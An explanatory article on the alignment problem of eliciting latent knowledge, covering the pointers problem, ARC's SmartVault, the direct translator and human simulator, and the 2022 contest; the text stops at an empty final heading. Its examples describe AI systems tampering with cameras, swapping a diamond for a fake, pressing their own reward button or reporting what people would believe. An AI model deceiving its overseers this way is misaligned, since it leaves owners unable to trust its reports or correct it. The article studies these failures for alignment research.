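# Translation between AI and human world models in eliciting latent knowledge

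## World models, latent variables and the pointers problem

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. A system that learns to predict the world may work out facts that no camera or sensor shows to the people running it, and it may hold those facts in a form that nobody can read. The problem is to find a way to train the system to report them truthfully, in terms people understand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. ARC's announcement of the work described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Alignment researchers had already met that difficulty under other names, including the pointers problem, and the older version explains why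 anyone would want such a map.

### World models and their variables

Someone who sees a wet street in the morning will usually conclude that it rained overnight, even if they didn't see the rain. The conclusion comes from a *world model*, an internal representation that a person or an AI uses to explain and predict observations. The wet street is an observation, and the overnight rain is a *latent variable*, a quantity inferred from observations rather than observed directly. The other likely explanation, that a street-cleaning truck came past, is also a latent variable.

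One way to write down such a model is as a *Bayes net*, a graph in which each variable is a node and the probability of each node's values depends on its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Here "rain" and "truck" are the parents of "wet street". Suppose that it rains on one night in five, that the truck comes on one night in ten, independently of the weather, and that either one always wets the street while nothing else does. The street stays dry only if both are absent, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the probability of a wet street is 0.28. Once the person sees the wet street, the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.28, about 0.71. If the person also sees a dry lawn, which rain always wets and the truck never reaches, the probability of rain falls to zero and the truck must have come. Inference in a large Bayes net is the same kind of calculation over many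 more nodes.

A model's *ontology* is the set of variables and relations it uses to describe the world. The household's ontology contains rain and trucks. A forecasting program might predict the same wet street from pressure, humidity and temperature at thousands of grid points, without a single variable for "it rained here last night". Both models could correctly predict the state of every street and lawn. To learn from the program whether it had rained, someone would first have to work out which combinations of its numbers count as rain rather than heavy mist.

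Whether a variable is latent depends on the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines observable variables as those an agent has immediate access to when it makes a decision, and counts all others as latent for that decision. Astronomers inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so the planet was latent for them. It became observable for Johann Galle in September 1846, when he saw it through a telescope. An AI may similarly observe more than people do because it has extra sensors, but it may also infer more from the same data. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera feed and laser range measurements to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the range data, while the drone's software may infer the shapes and distances of nearby objects quite well.

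In ELK, a variable is therefore latent if the people asking the questions do not observe it, whether or not the AI does. This matters for training because people cannot directly mark an answer about such a variable right or wrong.

A neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, aren't labelled like the nodes of a Bayes net, so it is not obvious what it would mean for them to contain a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose that a network contains one if some simple function turns its activations into a simplified state of the world. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the input is a camera image, and the world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The function has to be simple, for instance linear, because a complex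 one might do all the computation itself and so reveal little about the network.

Under this definition, a system can predict accurately without having a world model. A program could use a lookup table of move sequences to predict every position in a game of tic-tac-toe, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. An AI could likewise predict very well without containing anything that a person would recognise as a description of the world, or anything that a simple function could turn into one.

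### Values that depend on unseen things

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, named and stated the pointers problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an agent with a causal world model who chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The person's utility function scores how good each outcome is. Wentworth's main claim is that the inputs to this function are mostly latent variables, which the person infers rather than observes directly. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, and hardly at all about the pattern of light that reaches their eyes.

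This causes trouble when someone else tries to help, because the variables belong to the person's own model. An AI with a different model may contain nothing that matches them. Wentworth compares this to a program that is supposed to learn to imitate a text-search tool but has no access to text and cannot take any as input. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, if any do. It also requires defining "correspond" precisely enough to build it into an AI's objective. The name comes from how latent variables seem to the person whose model contains them. "My neighbour is happy" seems to point to something in the world rather than to be a node in a model.

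Letting the AI learn what people want by asking them can fail, because people can judge only what they are shown. Suppose the AI shows someone pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the news rarely covers. Unless the AI already treats the genocide as important enough to draw attention to, the pictures will probably not show it, and the person will rank that world level with an otherwise identical one without the genocide. Occasionally a picture will show a mass grave, most likely in a news broadcast, and the person will rank that world low. The rankings then fit the conclusion that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. An AI that acted on this conclusion would do very well by the rankings while committing or permitting atrocities out of sight.

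More pictures would help in this case but would not fix the underlying fault. A ranking records the person's *estimate* of how good a world is, given what the pictures show, while the person's values concern the world's actual state. Formally, the estimate is an expected utility, which averages the utilities of all the states the world might be in, weighted by how probable each one is given the evidence. New evidence can therefore change the estimate without any change in the world. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend has had a happy life since. That hope concerns the friend's actual life, even if the person never finds out the truth. A convincing lie would raise the person's estimate without making the friend's life any better.

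Wentworth finds related faults in other ways of asking. If people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures, they have to predict the results using their own world models. Those models may be inaccurate, or may not include the action at all, as a premodern thinker's model did not include genetic engineering. Watching what people do works no better, because a person can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect, so their choices carry no information about that concern.

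So even an AI with unlimited predictive power has a problem. If it uses the human's model, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses its own, the variables that the human's utility depends on may be undefined in that model, and some of them, such as the happiness of ghosts, may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth thinks some cases are easier. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about the next, so even an alien with a very different world model would find the pattern useful. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later gave mathematical conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' latent variables. The tree argument gives reasonable grounds for hope about ordinary objects, but it does not show how an AI would store the pattern, which could be in one convenient variable or spread across a million.

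### Earlier forms of the problem

The first write-up known to ARC, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), concerns a single agent whose ontology, its account of what the world consists of, changes. De Blanc imagined an agent that was taught classical physics and given the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its ontology at all, so its goal no longer has a definition. De Blanc considered defining goals over sensor readings, which remain defined under any change of ontology, but rejected the idea because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment, and the signals it receives are only a proxy for those changes.

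De Blanc instead looked for a map from the states of the new ontology back to those of the old one, and valued each new state according to the old states it maps to. In his very small test example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that the corridor has five. He searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let either model simulate the other as closely as possible, both in the effects of each step and in what the agent would see. The best result from ten runs of the search matched the ends of the two corridors and divided the middle position of the longer one about evenly between the two inner positions of the shorter. With this result, the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation to use on large ontologies.

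Wentworth took the name "pointers" from earlier posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. One of them, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), comes very close to the central difficulty in ELK. Demski considered an AI that learns a model of the world purely by prediction, and a separate classifier that learns from labelled examples which states of that model count as building a bridge. Because the classifier's input is the state of the model and not the camera image, the AI should gain nothing by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera.

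The weak point is that people supply the labels, so the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "a situation that people recorded and labelled as building a bridge" will always fit at least as well as the intended one. Extra negative examples do not help, since nobody can label the same example both ways. Demski suggested asking people to classify imaginary worlds that contain no labellers, where the two hypotheses would give different answers. This would require someone to explain the AI's learned models to people, which he called a Pandora's box of its own.

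### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protects a diamond from thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but operating all the devices is too complicated for them, so they train an AI to do it. The AI's central part, the *predictor*, takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video it predicts the camera would record if the vault took those actions. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the action sequence whose video scores best.

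Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a robbery. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. All of these produce the same video and the same score. The procedure is in effect Wentworth's ranking of pictures, and it fails for the same reason. The owners want the diamond to be in the room, but their judgements depend only on whether it appears to be there.

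More cameras would make the deception harder. ARC supports adding them but does not want to depend on them, partly because they may fail against a capable enough system, and partly because people would have to keep adding sensors indefinitely to protect the diamond from their own security system.

ARC proposes using information that the predictor must already have. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone is going to tamper with it, then the tampering must play some part in the computation that produced the forecast. The predictor "knows" about the tampering in this loose sense. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the AI's performance.

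To get the information out, ARC adds a *reporter*. The predictor roughly works in two steps, first inferring what is going on and then producing a video from the result. The reporter is a second output component, or "head", that shares the first step and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owners can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked. The simplest way to train a reporter is to use situations that people fully understand and hope that it still answers truthfully in situations they don't. But a reporter that translates what the predictor has inferred can give the same answers throughout training as one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

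For most of their analysis, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason by inference in Bayes nets, and that the two nets differ. The predictor's nodes may stand for anything from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire. ARC accepts that real neural networks are messier than this. But it wants a training method that works whatever form the predictor takes, so it rejects any method that fails on a tidy predictor that could exist. It also doubts that messiness would make honest answers easier to obtain. The test seems sound for rejecting methods, but a method that passed it would still need to be shown to work on a real network.

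### How ARC relates ELK to the pointers problem

ARC calls this simplified case *ontology identification*. The AI reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the task is to find the correspondence. In the standard example of a mismatch, people think about solid objects and the AI thinks about atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but consider it unlikely in practice. An AI might also predict how society behaves using principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human concepts, and may not be anything a person would call a concept.

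"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the pointers problem in its related-work appendix as "essentially equivalent to ontology identification", with a framing midway between those of the older discussions and the report's own. It also gives considerable credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published de Blanc's paper when it was called the Singularity Institute.

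ELK still differs from this earlier work. De Blanc's agent revises its own ontology as it learns, whereas ARC starts from a model trained by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues regard this difference as mostly a matter of framing, but it turns the question into one about training data and penalties, which engineers can change. They also rely less on the idea that the inside of the predictor looks like a world model, so they treat ontology identification as only one part of ELK.

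Wentworth wants the correspondence so that an AI can use it to learn and pursue human values, whereas the aim in ELK is to get answers first, which people or some later procedure could then use to build goals. For the SmartVault, a reliable answer about whether the diamond is still there would be enough, without anyone having to specify what the diamond is worth or to whom.

ARC differs most from earlier work in the questions it considers. Much of the earlier work focused on borderline cases, where an AI pushes the world into states that human concepts were never made for. ARC restricts itself to *narrow elicitation*, which covers questions that already make sense to people and have an unambiguous answer. Suppose an AI explains influenza by viruses while its overseers explain it by miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease. ARC would not count a strange answer about miasma as a failure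 of the training method, because the overseers' idea is too vague for any answer to be plainly wrong. But suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects, and its overseers ask whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If someone has secretly swapped it for a lookalike, then "yes, it has been there the whole time" is wrong on any reading of the question.

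Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that the narrow version is enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people alive and well and give them time to become wiser, people can later work out the harder questions about what they want. If it is unclear whether the humans in a predicted future are still healthy, or still human, something has already gone wrong, and the AI's owners can reject the plan without settling the question.

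## Two reporters that fit the same training answers

Training on the SmartVault's easy cases could produce either of two reporters, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator* and the *human simulator*. The first translates what the predictor has inferred, and the second works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

### What each reporter computes

Both reporters start from the same material. ARC's simplified predictor is a Bayes net with one node each for the footage so far, the planned actions, and the footage to come, plus many other nodes. To make a forecast, it sets the footage so far and the actions to their known values and computes the probability of each combination of values for all the other nodes. This result, *z*, is the predictor's latent state, and the predictor reads the coming footage from it. The people who supply the training answers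 have their own Bayes net. They see the actions and both stretches of footage, infer the values of their nodes, and answer each question from the nodes it concerns.

The direct translator reads the parts of z that describe the vault. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A short routine then searches the points for the diamond and checks which of the human values its location falls under. With a routine like this for every human node, the translator can fill in the whole human net and answer from it as a person would.

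The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions from z and ignores the rest. It runs a copy of human inference on them, which fills in the same human nodes, and it answers from those. Written as functions of z, the two reporters are:

```
translator(z) = answer( f(z) )
simulator(z)  = answer( H( o(z) ) )
```

Here f maps the predictor's variables to human variables, o decodes the observations from z, and H is the inference a person would make from those observations. The last step, "answer", looks up the nodes the question concerns and is the same in both reporters. The translator answers from what a person ought to believe given everything the predictor has inferred, while the simulator answers from what a person would believe given the footage.

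An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two reporters' answers can be. Suppose the vault carries out a plan too complicated for people to follow. The predictor gives a 90% probability that a thief has stolen the diamond and a screen with a picture of it hides the theft, and a 10% probability that the diamond is safe. Both situations produce the same video, and a person watching it is 99% sure the diamond is safe. Someone then asks whether the diamond is in the room.

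The translator checks each situation for the diamond and weights the results by the predictor's probabilities. That gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it answers "no". The simulator decodes the video from each situation and gets the same video, and therefore the person's 99%, both times. Its sum is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.99, so it answers "yes". The probability the predictor assigns to theft doesn't affect the simulator's answer, since any other split between the two situations would also give 0.99. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) makes the same point about any two worlds with identical footage, which is that the simulator has to give the same answers in both, while the translator can tell them apart.

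On cases that people can judge, the difference disappears. The table adds two of them, again with invented numbers.

| Situation | Predictor's probability that the diamond is in the room | Person's probability after watching | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doors stay locked and nothing happens | 100% | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | 0% | 1% | No | No |
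| A thief takes the diamond behind a screen | 10% | 99% | No | Yes |

The training set that Christiano and colleagues consider contains only cases like the locked doors and the thief in full view. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can understand everything from the video and the actions, and any tampering is crude enough for them to spot. Human inference gets the right result in all these cases, so H(o(z)) and f(z) lead to the same answer. The two reporters therefore have the same *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces, and a million more cases of the same kind would not change that. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, might find either reporter.

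The two reporters would give different answers about the hidden theft, but it can't serve as a training case because the people labelling it would wrongly write "yes". Like other labelling errors, that label would favour the simulator.

### The same pair in the Game of Life

The vault example is only loosely described, so Christiano and colleagues also built one that they could write as code. It uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. In ARC's example, the grid is the entire physical world. The people who live in it cannot see individual cells, only the number alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000.

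The predictor has learned the true rules. It starts from a probability distribution over whole histories of the grid, throws out every history whose counts disagree with the observations so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Its latent state z is the resulting distribution.

The people explain the counts in terms of objects. In their theory, a D has size five and moves diagonally, an E has size 13 and moves along the rows or columns at twice D's speed, and an A has size four and stays still. When two objects collide, they become a patch of "Active" matter, which grows and shrinks at random. At each step, an Active patch has a 5% chance of decaying to an A and a 2% chance of emitting a D. The people rely on these statistical rules of thumb, although the cells themselves follow exact laws. Like the predictor, they reason by discarding possibilities that do not fit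 the counts, but the possibilities they consider are histories of objects.

Each familiar object does correspond to a precise pattern of cells. A D, for instance, is the five-cell pattern that players of the game call a glider. Suppose that every question asks how probable it is that a given place contains a given object at a given time. The two reporters then look like this, in a simplified form of ARC's pseudocode:

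```
translator(z, object, place, time):
    pattern = cell_pattern_of(object)
    total = 0
    for each cell_history in z:
        if pattern appears at place in cell_history at time:
            total += probability of cell_history
    return total

simulator(z, object, place, time):
    total = 0
    for each cell_history in z:
        counts = count_live_cells(cell_history)
        belief = human_inference(counts)
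        for each object_history in belief:
            if object is at place in object_history at time:
                total += probability of cell_history
                         * probability of object_history
    return total
```

The translator checks for the glider itself. The simulator uses the cells only to get the counts, then predicts what a person would conclude from them. Most of the time the two agree. But suppose that five cells die near the edge of one block while five unrelated cells come alive just across the border, with exactly the timing of a glider crossing it. People would see one block's count fall by five and the next block's rise by five, and would conclude that a D had crossed. The simulator would therefore report a D with near certainty, while the translator would report a probability of zero because none of the predictor's histories contains a glider.

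All the difficulty of ELK sits in one line of this code, the call to `cell_pattern_of`. Someone who knows the Game of Life could fill in that function by hand in a few minutes. The people inside the grid could not, because they have never seen a cell. They would have to train it, and the only training answers they can supply come out of `human_inference`. (Which reporter would be the smaller or faster program depends on how many cells the objects contain.)

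ARC later returned to the same grid in *Finding gliders in the game of life*, using it as a simple stand-in for physics. The post treats finding a glider among cells as the same task as finding a strawberry within a model of quantum field theory.

### The strawberry and the button

The strawberry comes from an older discussion of the same ambiguity. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an imagined AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. One person places objects on the pedestal, another presses a button when they see a strawberry there, and the AI learns what a strawberry is from the button presses.

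Several concepts would sort the examples correctly, including "strawberry", "thing that makes the person at the button think of a strawberry", and "any chain of events that ends with the button going down". A realistic plastic strawberry would satisfy the last two. A small robot that ran over and pressed the button itself would satisfy the last. Yudkowsky described the label as the final link in a causal chain that runs from the farm to the strawberry, the pedestal, the person's eyes and judgement, and then the finger on the button. The people mean to pick out a link near the start of this chain, but the only signal they can give is the button press at its end.

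He also argued that concepts from further along the chain will fit the labels *better* once the AI is clever enough to form them. Suppose the person at the button slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. The concept of a strawberry can't explain that label, but a concept that covers anything that presses the button can. Experiments don't help the AI choose the intended concept either. If it tests a plastic strawberry, the person presses the button, which confirms the wrong concept. The problem may stay hidden for a long time, because an AI that understands strawberries but not psychology can form only the intended concept. It forms the better-fitting one later, when it is more capable and its developers may have stopped checking.

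Yudkowsky considered forbidding the AI to use a model of the person in its concept. He worried that the AI would learn the forbidden concept anyway, as a description of the object so elaborate that it amounted to a model of someone looking at it. Even so, he did not think the problem was beyond machine learning.

This is the pointers problem from the previous section, applied to answers instead of values. The labels in ELK fit where the diamond is and where a person thinks it is equally well. In Yudkowsky's argument, the wrong concept fit better because the labeller made mistakes. Christiano and colleagues leave mistakes out of their argument, and the human simulator still fits the labels as well as the translator does.

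They also changed where the simulator gets its knowledge of people. Yudkowsky's AI understands the person at the button because it understands the world in general, and Christiano had earlier pictured a reporter that similarly borrows the predictor's model of human behaviour. In the 2021 report, the reporter has its own model of people. This version needs fewer assumptions, since it works even if the predictor knows nothing about people. It also seems harder to defeat, because a reporter cut off from the predictor's model of people could still learn to simulate them on its own.

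### Would an AI that understands English already have the translation?

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised an obvious objection to this in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, and modern language models have made it more tempting. He expected an advanced AI to understand very well what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of those people would want the words to refer to. One could then find the AI's variable for happiness just by saying "happiness". Getting the AI to care about happiness would be a separate matter, which Ngo suggested calling the "motivation problem".

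Wentworth replied that even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the AI, people need a way to pick them out before they can build a training signal on them. He imagined an AI whose only goal is to have its owner press a button as often as possible. The owner offers to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the owner has in mind and still provide a design with side effects that the owner will notice only after pressing the button.

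Ngo thought that this conflated two problems. Someone could talk with an alien until both agree on what human happiness is, and the alien might still not care about it. That seems very different from a child believing in ghosts, where the concept has nothing to refer to. Ngo added that the way to get the alien to act on the concept would depend on the alien. One might obey a spoken command, another might need training on labelled examples, and a third might need surgery on particular neurons. Wentworth answered that all these cases share the requirement he cares about, that the command, the examples or the choice of neurons must pick out the intended thing and nothing else.

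Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "the AI understands what I mean", and the distinction fits ELK closely. It could mean that the AI has matched each of the speaker's concepts with one of its own that refers to the same things in the world, or that the AI is very good at predicting what the speaker will do and say when using certain words. The commenter asked whether getting better at prediction would ever amount to having matched the concepts.

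A reporter that relied on matched concepts would be a direct translator, and one that relied on predicting the speaker would be a human simulator. The argument also doesn't depend on motivation in ELK, because the reporter only has to answer a question in plain English, not care about diamonds. It can understand the question perfectly and still compute the wrong function, because an AI that is good at English has variables both for diamonds and for what people say about them. Ngo may well be right that the AI contains the variables people want, but training on answers in English doesn't select them over the others, so Wentworth's reply holds on this point.

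Leo Gao made a similar argument in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* (2023). People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that gives the wrong answer for a good enough fake. Learning that procedure, including its weaknesses, helps a model predict how people will act around fake trees. The concept of what is *actually* a tree helps much less with that prediction. Gao tried defining this concept as the view people would reach if they studied biology indefinitely, but noted that the process might never settle. Asking the model in English for the real thing therefore "just passes the buck".

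Gao compared the situation to a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of the scene outside. The person may fully understand that the question is about what is really going on, but they still have to make sense of billions of simulated molecules before they can answer it.

A reader objected that a model acting in the real world under live human feedback would have to learn how human concepts match reality. Gao answered that the model could fool the person giving feedback as easily as before, for example by replacing a real tree with a papier-mâché one. Gao still had some optimism because some concepts may be so widely useful that even a very alien model would contain them or something close to them, but expected the match to get worse as models surpass people.

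These arguments are about which reporters training fails to rule out, not which one a real network would learn. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues thought that large language models might do most of their thinking in human concepts, but that some of it might be quite alien. If so, they expected it to become less and less clear whether a model's words explained what it believed or predicted what a person would say.

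### The builder and the breaker

ARC looks for a way to train the reporter by playing a game with two roles. A *builder* proposes a training method. A *breaker* then describes a predictor on which the method might fail. The builder says what the reporter ought to do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may ask for details and try to show that the breaker's scenario contradicts itself, or that training would produce the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new scenario. Otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

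The two reporters come from one round of this game, in which the builder proposed training on easy questions and hoping that this would be enough. Christiano and colleagues usually leave the details vague on both sides, as mathematicians do with a proof they are confident they could write out in full. They hoped that the game would end with a method that works on paper and is ready for experiments. Otherwise, it might produce a case where every method they can think of fails, which would make them doubt that ELK is possible at all.

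To win a round, the breaker has to describe a reporter that gives a plainly bad answer even though the model knows better. The model must understand the question, and it counts as understanding if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved. ARC's rules therefore include Ngo's premise. The answer must also be indisputably wrong, so it usually concerns something concrete and typical, such as a diamond that is no longer in the room. Finally, the model must know that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign of this is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place. All three conditions would be met if a vault predicted footage of a diamond *because* it was about to swap the diamond for a convincing fake, and the reporter denied the swap.

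Requiring an indisputable error limits the game to narrow elicitation, which Christiano and colleagues explain in terms of causes. If a camera shows people living normal lives, the ordinary explanation is that they are living normal lives. But the data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be facing a screen. The figures might be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the picture looks normal only because someone made it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all of these, but it doesn't have to explain the trick. ARC would even accept "it happened by chance" when the truth is beyond human understanding, as long as the reporter does not report the ordinary explanation as true.

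They tried this standard on some odd cases. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain affect what he says. Alice asks him for a random number and he says seven. "It was random" is an acceptable explanation even if he would have said another number without the machines, because people have no more detailed account of how anyone picks a number. If she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris, people do have a more detailed account, which is that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and supplies the word, "he learned it in school" is plainly false.

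ARC also uses the strawberry example. If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, ARC does not require a correct answer about whether it is a strawberry, because nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count. People can instead ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of another strawberry plant, and people can trace that history back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. An imitation would not have this history, so asking about it avoids the task Yudkowsky set his AI, which was to learn exactly what belongs in the category.

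With a successful method, the model and its attached reporter must also forecast about as well and run about as fast as the predictor would alone. Training them can't take much more computation than training the predictor. Otherwise, developers would have a reason not to use the method.

### Why one counterexample is enough

Under these rules, a single coherent scenario in which a method fails is enough to reject it, however unlikely the scenario. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. For example, a method might depend on AI being unable to outwit people, and experiments on weaker systems might not reveal the problem. They also found worst-case work faster, because they could try out many methods on paper in the time it would take to implement one, and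 could use simple imagined predictors instead of messy real networks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

A reviewer who entered the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later contest objected to the standard in a review posted under ARC's announcement of the problem. The reviewer found it more natural to rank proposals by how much each lowers the chance of disaster, and wanted some discussion of medium-difficulty cases. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI in two years and still had no worst-case solution. The objection is strong for anyone choosing a method to use now, since a method that fails only on strange predictors could still be the best available. It is weaker against using the game to find out where methods fail. Christiano and colleagues expected the counterexamples to be useful even if no method survives,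 because each describes a failure that people can then measure and watch for.

The worst-case rule also affects how much it matters that no real AI is a Bayes net. A trained network might use rough heuristics, switch between models for different situations, reason by deduction, or keep learning internally while it runs. ARC replies that a method must work on any predictor that could exist, but this will convince only someone who already accepts the worst-case rule.

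Christiano and colleagues give three other reasons to start with a predictor that uses a Bayes net. They think a messy predictor would probably still use something like Bayes-net inference for parts of its work, alongside other strategies. They tried several other simple kinds of predictor and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. They also say it would be strange for a method to work on real networks but fail on this simpler case, where it is at least clear what an honest reporter would do. These arguments make the Bayes net a reasonable first test, but not the only one, because a predictor may also contain learned processes that pursue goals or build further models of their own. Christiano and colleagues said they could not tell whether matching the two ontologies was 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%.

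### The 2022 contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the builder's role to the public and offered prizes for proposed methods. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and gave another 24 proposals honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000.

To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed so far, but it did not have to solve ELK. Defeating a winning proposal therefore took a new counterexample or a further pessimistic assumption about the predictor or the world. Honourable mentions went to the best of the ideas that a known counterexample could defeat. The judges admitted to many close calls and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so not winning a prize is weak evidence about an idea's worth.

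The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by how many good entries it received and by how similar they were. Several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. A handful of families covered about 90% of the submissions. In the most popular family of prize-winners, with 16 entries on the published list, the reporter is rewarded for being useful to a second AI. ARC organised its account of the results by the counterexamples that defeated the entries.

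## Training on questions people can answer

Better labels could separate the two reporters by covering cases where the reporters disagree and somebody knows the right answer. After easy cases proved insufficient, Christiano and colleagues sought such labels from people who knew more. They considered the person operating the vault, then people with AI assistants, and finally people who had adopted a new world model. The breaker countered the first two proposals with a reporter that simulates the better-informed people. The third proposal faced the pointers problem.

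### Labels from the operator

Training only on easy cases was a reasonable first attempt, because the most natural way for a network to answer questions might be to translate what the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for ordinary regularisation, such as stopping training early, which discourages needlessly odd solutions. They expected it to exclude a reporter that answers correctly in every year except 2022, when it says "banana". But the human simulator is a sensible solution, because people wrote the training answers and a network can fit them by modelling how people answer.

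Suppose instead that a trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool an observer, and then answers the questions. In ARC's example, the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around flaw 9. The observer studies the video and the actions, happens to think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same answer, which contradicts the operator's label. The direct translator answers correctly unless the plan has also fooled the predictor.

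The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer. The operator's plan uses only ideas that the observer already has, and the observer would understand it at once if somebody explained it. A reporter could therefore keep the same human Bayes net and run much better inference in it, checking all hundred flaws. It couldn't do perfect inference, since an operator could encrypt a message that no observer could feasibly decode, but its inference only has to match the predictor's. If the predictor correctly forecast that the video would look normal, it must have identified the flaw that the operator used, and the improved simulator would find it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the translator would also answer wrongly. No training case then favours the translator, although a penalty on running time might, because the extra inference takes computation.

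The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault relies on something missing from the human net. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Even the most careful reasoning within the human model would not reveal it. Predicting what an operator would say would not help either, because a human operator who carried out this attack would almost certainly have stumbled on it by chance and would be as surprised as the observer to learn what had happened.

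### Assistants and the cost of understanding

If the human net lacks something, people could try to add it. They already do this by reading, running experiments and arguing with each other, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science". AI assistants might do it much faster, but training them safely is an unsolved problem. Proposals such as debate and iterated amplification would, roughly, train AI only on tasks that break down into pieces small enough for a person to judge. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that these proposals work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. An assisted operator could then discover the fact about transistors, use it in an attack, and label the result correctly.

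The counterexample concerns the computation needed for training. Gradient descent built the predictor's net out of whatever changes lowered its error, while the assistants extend the human net through changes that people can follow. There is no particular reason to expect both processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, with a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second model might well take far more computation to train.

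Under ARC's limit on training costs, the assistants may never catch up with the predictor. The concern is then a reporter that reasons as well as it can in the best model that people and their assistants could build within that limit. This reporter agrees with every training label but misses any tampering that depends on knowledge beyond that model.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a builder might refute this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can, but they did not see how to make that argument. The counterexample depends heavily on the limit on cost. A developer willing to pay several times as much for a model that people understand could avoid it, at least while the difference in cost stayed that small.

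Many entrants in the 2022 contest also proposed AI assistants. The Alignment Research Center replied that its human simulator already represents the end point of a process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next. It granted that a simulator of that end point might be too slow or complex to be a threat, or might even answer every question correctly. But someone would have to show this, and show that the extra complexity matters for predicting the training data.

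### Adopting the model that predicts best

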